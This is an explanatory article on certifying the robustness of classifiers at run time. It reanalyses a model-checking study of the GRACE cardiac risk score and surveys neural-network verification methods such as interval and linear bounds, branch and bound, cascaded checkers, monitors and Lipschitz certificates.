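A model checker is more useful when the classifier's rules share features. Suppose one rule adds 10 points if age is at least 50, and another adds 10 points if age is below 50 and systolic pressure is below 100. If age ranges from 44 to 52 and pressure stays below 100, exactly one rule applies to each altered patient, so the two rules together always add 10. Adding each rule's highest value gives 20. This method would still be sound, but it could withhold a certificate from a patient who should get one. Spin follows each combination of values through the whole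 program and gets the right total.

Spin can also list all the counterexamples, or as many as the user asks for. The highest total gives an altered patient whose four measurements have all changed at once, which is less informative for a doctor than "this patient would be high risk at 50". Martins leaves the analysis of these lists to another research team, so the study doesn't show whether they help.

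The same Promela program was also used at design time, when Spin searched a coarse grid over the whole operating range of GRACE, with steps such as ten years for age, to confirm that every combination of values on the grid leads to an answer. The search took 85 seconds, 9.2 gigabytes of memory and about 125 million states. Two simpler scores for similar patients, PURSUIT and TIMI, took only 0.04 seconds each, so Martins applied the run-time check only to GRACE.

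Another design-time check tested rules such as "a patient of 90 or older in Killip class 3 or 4 is high risk" and found no violations. Martins derived these rules by inspecting the scores themselves, because the pandemic had prevented a consultation with a medical expert. The result therefore does not show that the scores agree with medical knowledge.

### Results for the 460 patients

The check labelled 384 patients (83.5%) confident and 76 (16.5%) not confident. GRACE's published accuracy was 0.573 in the confident group and 0.461 in the not-confident group. Martins and colleagues conclude that patients close to the decision boundary tend to be misclassified.

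The workshop paper reports rates to four decimal places, which is enough to recover the patient counts. For example, the second group has 76 patients and a specificity of 0.4459. Specificity is the share of patients without an event whom the classifier rates low risk, and in a group of this size only 33 out of 74 gives 0.4459, so two patients had an event. Sensitivity, the share of patients with an event whom the classifier rates high risk, is 1.00, so GRACE rated both of them high risk.

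| | Confident | Not confident | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 384 | 76 | 460 |
| Rated high, event followed | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Rated high, no event | 158 | 41 | 199 |
| Rated low, event followed | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Rated low, no event | 195 | 33 | 228 |
| Accuracy | 0.573 | 0.461 | 0.554 |
| Sensitivity | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Specificity | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The last column is the sum of the two groups and has 33 events, which matches the description of the data. The paper's own row for all patients has a sensitivity of 0.7941, which is 27 out of 34 events. One patient whom GRACE rated low therefore seems to be counted as an event in that row but as a non-event in the groups.

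The time limit may explain this mismatch. The data description uses 30 days, but the dissertation's later experiment uses 40, and a patient with an event between the two limits would produce the mismatch. One patient hardly changes the accuracy, but there are so few events that it changes the sensitivity by more than two percentage points. AI4Europe's *VERIFAI*, the catalogue entry for the released software, describes a different outcome, a return to emergency care within six months of leaving hospital.

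The difference in accuracy between the groups is 11.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6.2 points. If the check had no relation to accuracy, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the check finds errors. GRACE made 205 errors, and 41 of them were among the 76 patients the check flagged. Flagging 76 patients at random would have caught about 34.

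The sensitivity of 1.00 is even weaker evidence, because it rests on two events. If the true sensitivity near the boundary were 0.81, as in the confident group, GRACE would still flag both events about 65% of the time. Martins and colleagues read the figure as a sign that GRACE tends to rate patients near the boundary as high risk. It did so for 43 of 76 (57%), compared with 183 of 384 (48%) in the confident group, but chance could easily produce that difference.

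That difference in ratings accounts for most of the gap in accuracy. GRACE rates about half of all patients high risk, and only 12% of those go on to have an event, so nearly all of its errors are false alarms. Among patients rated high risk, the rating was wrong for 86% of the confident group and 95% of the not-confident group. Among those rated low risk, it was wrong for 3% and 0%, respectively. If the not-confident group had contained the same share of high ratings as the confident group, its accuracy would have been about 0.55, less than 3 points below the confident group's. GRACE's rating of a patient as high or low risk predicted its errors far better than the check did.

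Accuracy is also an awkward measure for a risk score. A doctor who calls a patient high risk usually means that the patient is more likely than others to have an event, which may be true even if no event follows. A program that rated all 460 patients low risk would be 93% accurate but useless.

Missed events are probably the errors that matter most in an emergency department, and all six are in the confident group. A doctor who reviewed every patient flagged by the check in this sample would therefore have found none of them. However, the not-confident group has only 33 patients rated low, so at the confident group's rate we would expect only about one missed event there, and finding none is not surprising.

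The label "confident" makes this worse, because a doctor who reads it as "probably right" would be misled about the six patients. AI4Europe's catalogue entry describes the software as estimating whether a forecast's confidence level is above a safety threshold the user chooses, but the program in the dissertation doesn't compute a confidence level.

### Sending flagged patients to a fallback classifier

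Martins then used a fallback classifier for the patients who failed the check. The seven fallbacks were PURSUIT, TIMI and five classifiers trained on the hospital's own data.

The experiment split the 460 patients at random 50 times, using about two thirds for training and one third for testing. Each split kept the same proportion of events in both parts, so a training set had about 22 events and a test set about 11. To compensate for having so few events, the training procedure used a method called SMOTE to create artificial event patients between existing ones.

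With the narrow ranges given above, the ensemble used GRACE's classification for 83.7% of patients on average. With wider ranges of ±6 years, ±8 beats per minute, ±9 mmHg and ±0.3 mg/dL, this fell to 74.3%. The table gives averages over the 50 splits. F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed events. It is twice the number of correctly predicted events, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the missed events.

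| Fallback | Alone: F1 / sensitivity / specificity | With GRACE, narrow ranges | With GRACE, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRACE only) | 0.20 / 0.79 / 0.53 | – | – |
| PURSUIT | 0.19 / 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.21 / 0.79 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.79 / 0.56 |
| TIMI | 0.16 / 0.72 / 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.79 / 0.51 | 0.19 / 0.79 / 0.51 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 / 0.21 / 0.82 | 0.22 / 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.21 / 0.68 / 0.62 |
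| Logistic regression | 0.18 / 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.76 / 0.57 | 0.19 / 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.10 / 0.29 / 0.65 | 0.20 / 0.76 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.72 / 0.58 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.15 / 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.19 / 0.73 / 0.53 |
| Support vector machine | 0.19 / 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.21 / 0.76 / 0.57 | 0.19 / 0.67 / 0.59 |

PURSUIT gives the most balanced improvement. Over all 460 patients, its gain in specificity would mean roughly 9 to 13 fewer false alarms, with no change in sensitivity. The decision tree under the narrow ranges has the highest F1. It would avoid about 26 false alarms and miss about one more event. Under the wide ranges, it would avoid about 38 false alarms and miss nearly four more events. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed heart attack, which F1 doesn't measure.

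None of the combinations has a higher sensitivity than GRACE alone. In the recalculated counts for the narrow ranges, the check flagged two patients who had an event, and GRACE had already rated both as high risk. The check flagged none of the six patients whose events GRACE missed, so no fallback could have found another event.

The decision tree rates most patients low risk, so on its own it finds only 21% of events. This works well among the flagged patients, because only 2 of the 76 had an event. A fallback that rated every flagged patient low risk would do about as well on F1. From the recalculated counts, it would raise F1 from 0.21 to 0.23 and specificity from 0.53 to 0.63, but lower sensitivity from 0.82 to 0.76. Martins also attributes the tree's result to a bias towards low risk, which offsets GRACE's opposite bias near the boundary. A higher GRACE threshold might have the same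 effect without a second classifier.

In an earlier project, Paredes, Rocha and colleagues (2016) combined risk scores on the same 460 patients. Their paper, *New approaches for improving cardiovascular risk assessment*, describes converting each score into a simple probability model, merging the models, and adjusting the result with an optimisation program. The merged model had a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.73. A second method, which chose a score for each patient based on similar patients, reached 0.76 and 0.70. Both methods had much higher specificity than GRACE with PURSUIT as fallback, and similar sensitivity. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the optimisation fitted the merged model to patient data while GRACE and PURSUIT kept their published points, and Paredes and colleagues ask for tests on further data. Still, the results suggest that these patients' records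 contain information that the fallback arrangement doesn't use.

### Two missing controls

The experiment compares each combination with GRACE alone, so it doesn't show whether the boundary check chose the right patients to hand over. A control could hand the same share of patients to the fallback at random, and the published averages are enough to calculate its expected result. With PURSUIT and the narrow ranges, for example, GRACE would decide 83.7% of cases with a sensitivity of 0.79 and PURSUIT the other 16.3% with a sensitivity of 0.65, for an overall sensitivity of 0.77.

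| Fallback and ranges | Random choice: sensitivity / specificity (estimated) | Boundary check: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| PURSUIT, narrow | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
| PURSUIT, wide | 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.56 |
| Decision tree, narrow | 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.59 |
| Decision tree, wide | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.62 |

The boundary check does better in all four cases, mostly on sensitivity. For the narrow ranges, this is mainly because it flagged few patients with an event, which left the weaker fallback few events to miss. A random selection of 76 patients would contain between five and six events on average, and two or fewer about 7% of the time, so the advantage could be luck. The 50 splits don't rule out luck, because they reshuffle the same 460 patients and the same few events.

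The other control is to hand over the patients whose totals are closest to 145. This takes one subtraction per patient and needs no ranges. It would select different people from the boundary check. For example, the patient with 144 points in the middle of every band would go to the fallback before the 48-year-old with 133. If this control worked as well as the boundary check, the search through altered patients would add nothing to the choice of classifier, although it could still supply counterexamples. Comparing the two methods requires each patient's total, which the published counts don't include. The code is public, but Martins notes that access to the patient records requires a non-disclosure agreement.

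## How can the neighbourhood be searched fast enough?

Spin could check every altered version of a patient's data because GRACE has only four measurements to vary, each with a few possible values. An image of 784 pixels has about 10^374 altered versions even if each pixel can take only three values. A boundary check for an image classifier therefore has to analyse ranges of inputs at once or search only a small part of the neighbourhood.

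Most methods for searching the neighbourhood are designed for neural networks that consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The check is easy if every ReLU's input stays on one side of zero throughout the neighbourhood, because the network is then a linear function there. The difficulty comes from ReLUs whose inputs change sign within the neighbourhood.

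### Interval bounds

Take a network with a single input x and a single score:

s = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.2

The classifier predicts class A if its score s is positive and class B otherwise. The input x = 1 has a score of 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it is classified as A. With a radius of 0.4, the neighbourhood runs from 0.6 to 1.4.

The fastest approach is to pass this interval through the network one operation at a time:

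1. ReLU(x) lies between 0.6 and 1.4.
2. x − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and so does ReLU(x − 0.5).
3. The lowest possible score is 0.6 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.5, and the highest is 1.4 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.1.

These bounds allow both positive and negative scores, so the check is inconclusive. The value −0.5 comes from using x = 0.6 in the first term and x = 1.4 in the second, but any single input has the same x in both terms.

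Exact reasoning can certify this neighbourhood. Both x and x − 0.5 are positive throughout it, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged and s = x − (x − 0.5) − 0.2 = 0.3. Below x = 0.5 the second ReLU returns zero and the score becomes x − 0.2, so the decision boundary is at x = 0.2, a distance of 0.8 from the input. Interval bounds give a lowest score of 0.3 − 2r for a small radius r, so they can certify this input only up to a radius of 0.15.

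### Straight-line bounds

Much of this loss disappears if the program carries formulas in x through the network instead of plain numbers. A ReLU that stays on one side of zero already is a straight line. If its input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the program encloses the ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1

With a radius of 0.7, for example, x runs from 0.3 to 1.7 and x − 0.5 runs from −0.2 to 1.2. The upper line for the second ReLU is 0.857(x − 0.3), so the score is at least x − 0.857(x − 0.3) − 0.2 = 0.143x + 0.057. The minimum of this bound is 0.1, at x = 0.3, so the input gets a certificate. Interval bounds for the same radius would allow a score as low as −1.1.

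Several verification programs use bounds of this kind. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how they handle a classifier with many classes. They compute a lower bound on the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score. If all these bounds are positive, the classifier is locally robust.

Straight-line bounds are sound but incomplete. Suppose the last term of the network is +0.2 instead of −0.2. The score then never falls below 0.2, so every input belongs to class A. For an input of 0 and a radius of 1, the lower line for the first ReLU is αx and the upper line for the second is 0.25(x + 1). The best choice of α is 0.25, which gives a lower bound of −0.05 on the score, so the bounds cannot certify the input even though no counterexample exists.

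### Exact solving

Dividing the problem at x = 0 solves this example. If x is negative, both ReLUs return zero and s = 0.2. If x lies between 0 and 1, the first ReLU returns x and the upper line for the second is 0.5x, so s is at least 0.5x + 0.2. These lower bounds are both positive, which certifies the whole neighbourhood.

This method is called branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out its steps:

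1. Compute a lower bound for the whole neighbourhood. If it is positive, issue a certificate.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU that can switch sides and create two smaller problems, one in which its input is negative and one in which it isn't.
3. Compute a bound for each smaller problem, set aside those with a positive bound, and divide the others again.
4. Issue a certificate when no problems remain.

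Many programs also look for a counterexample in each round and stop if they find one.

A program can divide the range of the input instead. Cutting the range from 0.6 to 1.4 into four equal parts makes even interval bounds sufficient for the original network, because the lowest possible score in each part is then 0.1. But halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would create 2^784 parts, and *Faster Verified Explanations* favours splitting on ReLUs when inputs have many features.

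A constraint solver reaches an exact answer by a different formulation. It receives the network as a set of equations and inequalities and looks for a point in the neighbourhood with a different class. One common version, mixed-integer programming, gives each undecided ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. The output y then has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. If the solver proves that no combination of these choices changes the class, the input gets a certificate. If it finds a combination that does, the corresponding input is a counterexample.

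Any exact method may have to check every combination of active and inactive states for the undecided ReLUs, and 50 undecided ReLUs have about 10^15 combinations. Good bounds can rule out most of these in large groups, but they are not guaranteed to. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

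### Searching for a counterexample

An attack-style search tries only to find a counterexample, not to prove that none exists. A popular version, projected gradient descent, starts at the input and finds which small change reduces the predicted class's lead fastest. It takes a step in that direction, moves back to the neighbourhood if the step left it, and repeats. If any point along the way receives a different class, one ordinary run of the classifier confirms the counterexample.

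The search can miss counterexamples. In the original one-input network, a radius of 0.9 extends the neighbourhood down to x = 0.1, where the score is −0.1. But the score is 0.3 everywhere between 0.5 and 1.9, so a search that starts at x = 1 has no slope to follow and never moves. Random starting points help because about 22% of the neighbourhood lies below 0.5, where the slope leads to the counterexample. Ten random starts would still all miss it about 8% of the time.

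The method needs access to the network's weights to compute the slope. Other attacks use only the classifier's answers to submitted inputs, so they have less information, but they can be used on another company's classifier.

### Running the checkers in sequence

Mangal and Păsăreanu (2022), in *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness*, combine a fast proof method, an attack and an exact solver into one run-time check. The order is as follows:

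1. A sound but incomplete checker runs first. If it issues a certificate, the check ends and the prediction stands.
2. If it doesn't, an attack looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, the check ends and the input fails.
3. If the attack finds nothing, an exact solver decides.

The first checker is incomplete, so it rejects some stable inputs. The attack finds many of the unstable inputs among those rejected with little computation, and the exact solver determines which of the remaining ones are stable.

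Mangal and Păsăreanu tested the sequence on two small networks. One classifies handwritten digits and has 112 ReLUs. The other has 196 ReLUs and predicts how alert a driver is from measurements of the car and the driver's eyes and heart. It uses data from a driving simulator and is meant to ensure that the driver can take over from an automated car. The first checker used a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. The attack was projected gradient descent, and the exact solver was Marabou. All radii are measured in the L2 norm.

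| Network | Radius | Certificate from first checker | Counterexample from attack | Settled by Marabou | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 92.11% | 7.12% | 0.76% | 0.01% |
| Digits | 1.58 | 45.02% | 49.52% | 5.28% | 0.18% |
| Driver | 0.05 | 54.36% | 35.77% | 8.49% | 1.38% |
| Driver | 0.15 | 42.19% | 45.68% | 10.90% | 1.23% |

Some inputs stayed unsettled because Marabou accepts only linear constraints, which cannot describe an L2 ball. Mangal and Păsăreanu therefore ran it on two boxes, the largest one inside the ball and the smallest one around it. A counterexample in the inner box is valid, and so is a certificate for the outer box, but some inputs yield neither. For a 784-pixel image and a radius of 0.3, the inner box lets each pixel change by only about 0.011, while the outer box allows 0.3.

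The sequence sent 0.77% of the digit inputs to Marabou, the exact solver, at the smaller radius, but 12% of the driver network's inputs at the larger radius. The paper's conclusion that the sequence rarely needs the exact solver fits the first result better than the second.

It also hardly ever prevented a needless alarm, which was its purpose. For nearly every input it settled, it found a counterexample. It produced certificates for only 0.02% of the driver inputs at the smaller radius, about two inputs, and for none in the other three tests. Even if every unsettled input was stable, the first checker alone would have raised a needless alarm on at most 1.4% of inputs in any test. For these networks, a system could have skipped the attack and the solver and reached almost the same verdicts.

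This is probably because both networks were trained to pass the same Lipschitz check that serves as the first checker. A network with ordinary training would probably pass it much less often, and the solver would then find more stable inputs among those that failed. An exact solver also cannot reduce the number of genuine failures, and the driver network failed the check on at least 44% of inputs at the smaller radius. If the system alerted the driver at every failure, it would be hard to use.

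Mangal and Păsăreanu report how many inputs each checker settled but no running times. The average time per input depends on these shares. For the driver network at the smaller radius it is

t₁ + 0.456·t₂ + 0.099·t₃

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the average times of the three checkers on the inputs they receive. If the solver takes ten seconds, it adds about one second to the average. But one input in ten still waits the full ten seconds, and in a moving car that wait matters more than the average.

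*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes a related design that runs several incomplete verifiers in sequence. The design certified at least as many inputs as the methods it was compared with and cut running time by up to about 90%.

Other systems reverse the first two steps. NNV, a verification program from Vanderbilt University, searches for counterexamples first and computes bounds only if it finds none. This order makes sense when most inputs fail, but when most are stable, as with the digits at a radius of 0.3, the initial search wastes time on over 90% of inputs.

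### Tree ensembles

Adding up the extremes gives an exact answer for GRACE because its points for each feature work like a small tree that uses only that feature. Most tree ensembles use the same feature in several trees, so there may be no single input that produces all the extremes at once. The same problem may arise with classification rules that share a feature.

For example, suppose one tree adds −2 if x is at most 0 and +1 otherwise, and another adds +3 if x is at most 5 and 0 otherwise. The classifier predicts class A if the sum is positive. Adding the lowest value of each tree gives −2, but this would require x to be both at most 0 and above 5. The three possible combinations give 1, 4 and 1, so the prediction is always class A.

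*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a program that uses both calculations. It can bound the output quickly by visiting each leaf once, much like the sum of extremes for GRACE. If that bound is too loose, VoTE goes through the trees one after another and narrows the box of possible inputs at each split. When the box becomes empty, as it does for x ≤ 0 and x > 5, VoTE drops that combination and every longer one that contains it. When it reaches a leaf in the last tree, all inputs in the remaining box receive the same output, and VoTE tests whether that output is acceptable.

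In the worst case, B trees of depth d have 2^(d·B) combinations of leaves, which is 2^500 for 25 trees of depth 20. Most of these combinations are impossible because the trees share features and their conditions contradict one another. VoTE also checks the smaller side of each split first to find empty boxes early. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found the method practical up to about this size when the data had few features. It struggled with images, where trees can split on many different pixels and fewer combinations are impossible. They argue that the method is simple enough for an authority to approve a program like VoTE for use during operation, which would be harder for a large neural network solver.

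### Comparing new decisions with earlier ones

All the proof methods above require access to the classifier's internals. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called Clemont that needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It stores every decision and, for each new input, searches for earlier inputs within a chosen distance. If any of these received a sufficiently different output, the monitor raises an alarm and shows a person all such earlier cases.

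In the one-input network, suppose the distance is 0.6 and the classifier has assigned x = 0.7 to class A. If it then assigns x = 0.15 to class B, the monitor raises an alarm because the two inputs are only 0.55 apart. The earlier input is a counterexample for the new one, so a boundary check with the same neighbourhood would fail too. But if 0.7 had never arrived, the monitor would raise no alarm, although 0.15 is just as close to the boundary. The monitor also can't raise an alarm until the second input of a pair arrives, when someone may already have acted on the first decision.

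Gupta and colleagues prove that a classifier that is not robust can still produce a sequence of decisions without any violations. They consider this an advantage in some ways, since weaknesses that never show up in practice may not matter. But a monitor that reports no violations does not certify any input as robust.

The time and memory needed for a search depend on the number and size of the stored inputs, not on the complexity of the classifier. Comparing a new input directly with 10,000 stored inputs of 150,500 numbers each takes about 1.5 billion subtractions and, at four bytes per number, about 6 gigabytes of memory. Clemont offers several faster methods that index the stored inputs so that a search can skip most of them. It rebuilds the index from time to time as new inputs arrive. For one of the measures, L∞, it can also divide the work among several processors. Gupta and colleagues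 report times from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision for classifiers with more than 350 million parameters and inputs of about 150,000 numbers.

The monitor is useful only if similar inputs arrive. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that even the two closest images in a standard test set of handwritten digits differed by 0.33 in L∞. Afzal and colleagues used radii of 0.03 and 0.05 for such digits. At these radii, the monitor would never raise an alarm on that test set, whatever the classifier's outputs. It should be more useful for tabular data with few features, where many people have similar entries, or when an attacker submits one altered version of an image after another. Gupta and colleagues also allow the monitor to measure distance with a second network that places images of similar content close together, but the alarm then depends on how well that network measures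 similarity.

### Present limits on size and speed

Exact methods have improved greatly, but it is hard to say how large a network they can handle. In 2017, an early solver verified properties of an aircraft collision avoidance network with 300 nodes. Gupta and colleagues write that verification usually fails for networks of more than 1,000 neurons. Yet *Faster Verified Explanations* applied branch and bound to networks with about 230,000 ReLUs and found counterexamples. Those networks were trained to be easier to verify, so size alone is a poor guide to what these methods can handle. Even there, on one handwritten digit, the program timed out on so many pixels that a large portion of the image stayed undecided.

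A time limit makes an otherwise complete method incomplete. At run time, a system can treat a time-out as a failed check, which keeps the check sound but causes more false alarms.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares seven programs on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The rules allowed up to six hours for each set, for example 100 inputs at 3.6 minutes each. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so the scoring strongly favoured sound programs. Speed earned no bonus, so a program that took three minutes scored as much as one that took a tenth of a second. A high rank therefore doesn't show that a program is fast enough to check inputs as they arrive.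 VNN-COMP scheduled its next competition for July 2026, and newer versions of the programs may do better.

VNN-COMP's organisers told participants in the 2025 competition that some inputs were counterexamples on one computer but not on another. Computers round numbers in slightly different ways, which can change the class of an input that lies almost exactly on the boundary. For a run-time check, it seems sensible to confirm each counterexample on the hardware that runs the classifier. Certificates are harder to protect, because a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the rounded calculation. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds.

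Ren and colleagues speed up branch and bound by computing the bound less often. Ordinary programs fix the side of one ReLU at a time and recompute the bound after each split. Since the bound usually rises with each split, Ren and colleagues fix several ReLUs before recomputing it. Suppose the bound first becomes positive after 13 splits. Computing it after every split takes 14 calculations, including one for the undivided problem. Trying 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 splits and then searching between 8 and 16 takes about nine. The program has to find the smallest number of splits that works because each additional split leaves another part of the neighbourhood to check separately.

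The bound can fall, though in the five networks that Ren and colleagues examined, it never did along 72% to 99% of the paths, depending on the network. A fall can send the search to the wrong depth and slow it down, but it doesn't invalidate a certificate, since every part still needs a positive bound. On 500 problems with handwritten digits and small photographs, the method reduced average time by 17% to 30%. That is useful, but not enough to bring a check that takes minutes down to a fraction of a second.

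Verifying several inputs together also saves time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's program, BaVerLy, groups inputs that activate similar ReLUs. It computes bounds for each input separately through the first layers, then merges the bounds and continues with the whole group. If the proof succeeds, it certifies every input in the group. If it fails, the program removes the input that seems responsible, checks it alone and continues with the others. It also uses results from earlier groups to choose the size of the next one. On average, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast as checking inputs one by one, and in the best case it cut the time from 24 hours to 6.

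Batches suit a hospital that checks a day's scans overnight, but a car can't wait for enough similar images to arrive. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen describe an earlier method that suits the car better. Before deployment, the program takes several hours to prove that certain regions inside the network always lead to the same class. When a new input arrives, it computes bounds layer by layer and stops as soon as they fall within one of these regions. The method works only with incomplete verifiers, so some stable inputs will still fail the check.

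## Can the distance be obtained without a search?

A boundary check can skip the search if there is a known limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change. Suppose the predicted class leads by 6 points, and a change of size 1 to the input can reduce that lead by at most 2. Then no change smaller than 3 can alter the prediction. This calculation takes one run of the classifier and one division. However, it is hard to find a limit that holds for every input and isn't far higher than necessary.

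### Lipschitz certificates

Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant. A classifier that turns an input x into a list of scores F(x) has the Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x') − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x' − x‖ for all inputs x and x'

with both sizes in the L2 measure. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known constant, explain how this leads to a certified radius. If the input changes by r, the list of scores changes by at most L·r. The predicted class loses its lead fastest if its own score falls while a rival's score rises by the same amount. Each score then moves by L·r/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2·L·r. The prediction cannot change while this is less than the margin, which gives

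certified radius = margin / (√2·L)

For a two-class classifier with a single score, the radius is |score|/L, without the √2. For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), L is the length of w, which is 5, so the input (3, 4) has a radius of 15/5 = 3. This is its exact distance from the boundary. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect the radius, because L changes by the same factor.

The result is less exact for the one-input network s = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.2. Its score changes at a rate of either 0 or 1, so L = 1. At x = 1 the score is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.3, although the boundary is 0.8 away. The radius is calculated for the worst case, in which the score immediately falls at the full rate, but here the score stays flat until x drops below 0.5.

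Computing the smallest valid L for a large network takes a lot of computation, so programs usually multiply the constants of its layers instead. A layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so its constant is 1. In the one-input network, the first layer copies a change of r to two places, so the change in its output has length √2·r. The second layer subtracts one number from the other, which can also stretch a change by √2 if the two numbers move in opposite directions. The product is 2 and the radius falls to 0.15, no better than with interval bounds. The product is too high because the first layer always moves both numbers in the same direction, so the second layer's worst case never occurs. These overestimates multiply with depth, so if each of 20 layers contributes a factor 1.5 times too high, the product is more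 than 3,000 times too high.

A large margin is therefore little evidence that an input is far from the decision boundary unless the constant L is known. Brau and colleagues show an image for which an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, yet the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with L = 1 has a margin of only about 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

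A Lipschitz check is sound but incomplete, and it produces no counterexample when it fails. It works best for L2 balls, because covering an L∞ ball around an image takes an L2 ball with a much larger radius.

### Globally robust networks

Engineers can make the bound more useful by designing the network to have a small constant. One method restricts the weights of each layer to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each of these layers has a constant of 1, so the product of their constants is also 1. Brau and colleagues point out that a small constant is not enough, because the network's margins may also be tiny. Training has to increase the margins as well.

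Globally robust networks, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, do this with an extra class that stands for "not certified". Its score is

runner-up's score + √2·L·ε

where ε is the radius that the engineer wants to certify. Suppose L = 1 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5. For ε = 0.3 the extra class scores 1.92, so the prediction stands. For ε = 0.4 it scores 2.07 and wins, and the network abstains. The extra class is never the right answer during training, so the network learns to give the correct class a lead large enough to beat it. The finished network has a boundary check built in.

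The usual measure is the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) cites a 2024 result of 78.1% at a radius of 0.141 as the state of the art on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The paper puts the accuracy of such networks at roughly 88%, so the network classifies about one image in ten correctly without certifying it. The radius is also small. A change of 0.141 spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values of a photograph moves each value by about two thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale.

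More training data raises certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5%, and they report gains of up to 8% from artificially generated images. Networks have also become much larger, and a 2026 design called LipNeXt scales to billions of parameters. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, remain a problem because their standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. Modified attention layers have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image classifier.

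### Classifiers that output their own distance

The one-input network could give the exact distance if its score were x − 0.2, which has the same boundary and equals 0.8 at x = 1. This score is the signed distance, which is the distance to the boundary on one side and minus the distance on the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that the signed distance of any two-class classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so limiting the constant to 1 doesn't, in principle, rule out any decision boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that the Lipschitz certificate equals the true distance for a signed-distance score.

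Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, extend the idea to many classes. In their signed distance classifiers, the difference between any two scores equals the signed distance to the boundary between those two classes. The margin is then the distance itself. The nearest point on the boundary is also easy to compute:

nearest boundary point = x − margin × gradient of the margin

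where the gradient is the direction in which the margin grows fastest, with a length equal to the rate of growth. Dividing the weights and offset of the linear classifier by 5 turns it into a signed distance classifier with the score 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 2. At (3, 4) the score is 3, and the nearest boundary point is (3, 4) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).

The gradient of a signed distance has length 1 wherever it exists. Brau and colleagues prove a partial converse, that a smooth score whose gradient has length 1 in a region around the boundary equals the signed distance close to the boundary. The only smooth functions whose gradient has length 1 everywhere are linear, like the example above, and these are too simple for most tasks. A useful network therefore needs kinks, where the gradient doesn't exist. The proposed design uses orthogonal layers, activation functions such as the absolute value,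 and a last layer in which the weight vectors of any two classes differ by a vector of length 1. The difference between any two scores then has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere.

A score whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere may not give the exact distance to the boundary. The score |x − 1| + 0.5 has a slope of 1 or −1 at every point except x = 1, but it never reaches zero, so there is no boundary. At x = 1 it still gives a distance of 0.5. Such a score can underestimate the distance but cannot overestimate it, so the network's margin is still a certified radius in exact arithmetic. Brau and colleagues report that their networks approximate the true distance in experiments.

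*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains a network with L = 1 to separate the training data from points drawn elsewhere. The network's score approximates the distance to the edge of the region the data occupy. This score could help catch inputs far from all training data, which a boundary check can miss.

### Errors in a certifier program

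Whether a certificate can be trusted also depends on the program that issues it. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the original program for globally robust networks certify fragile predictions.

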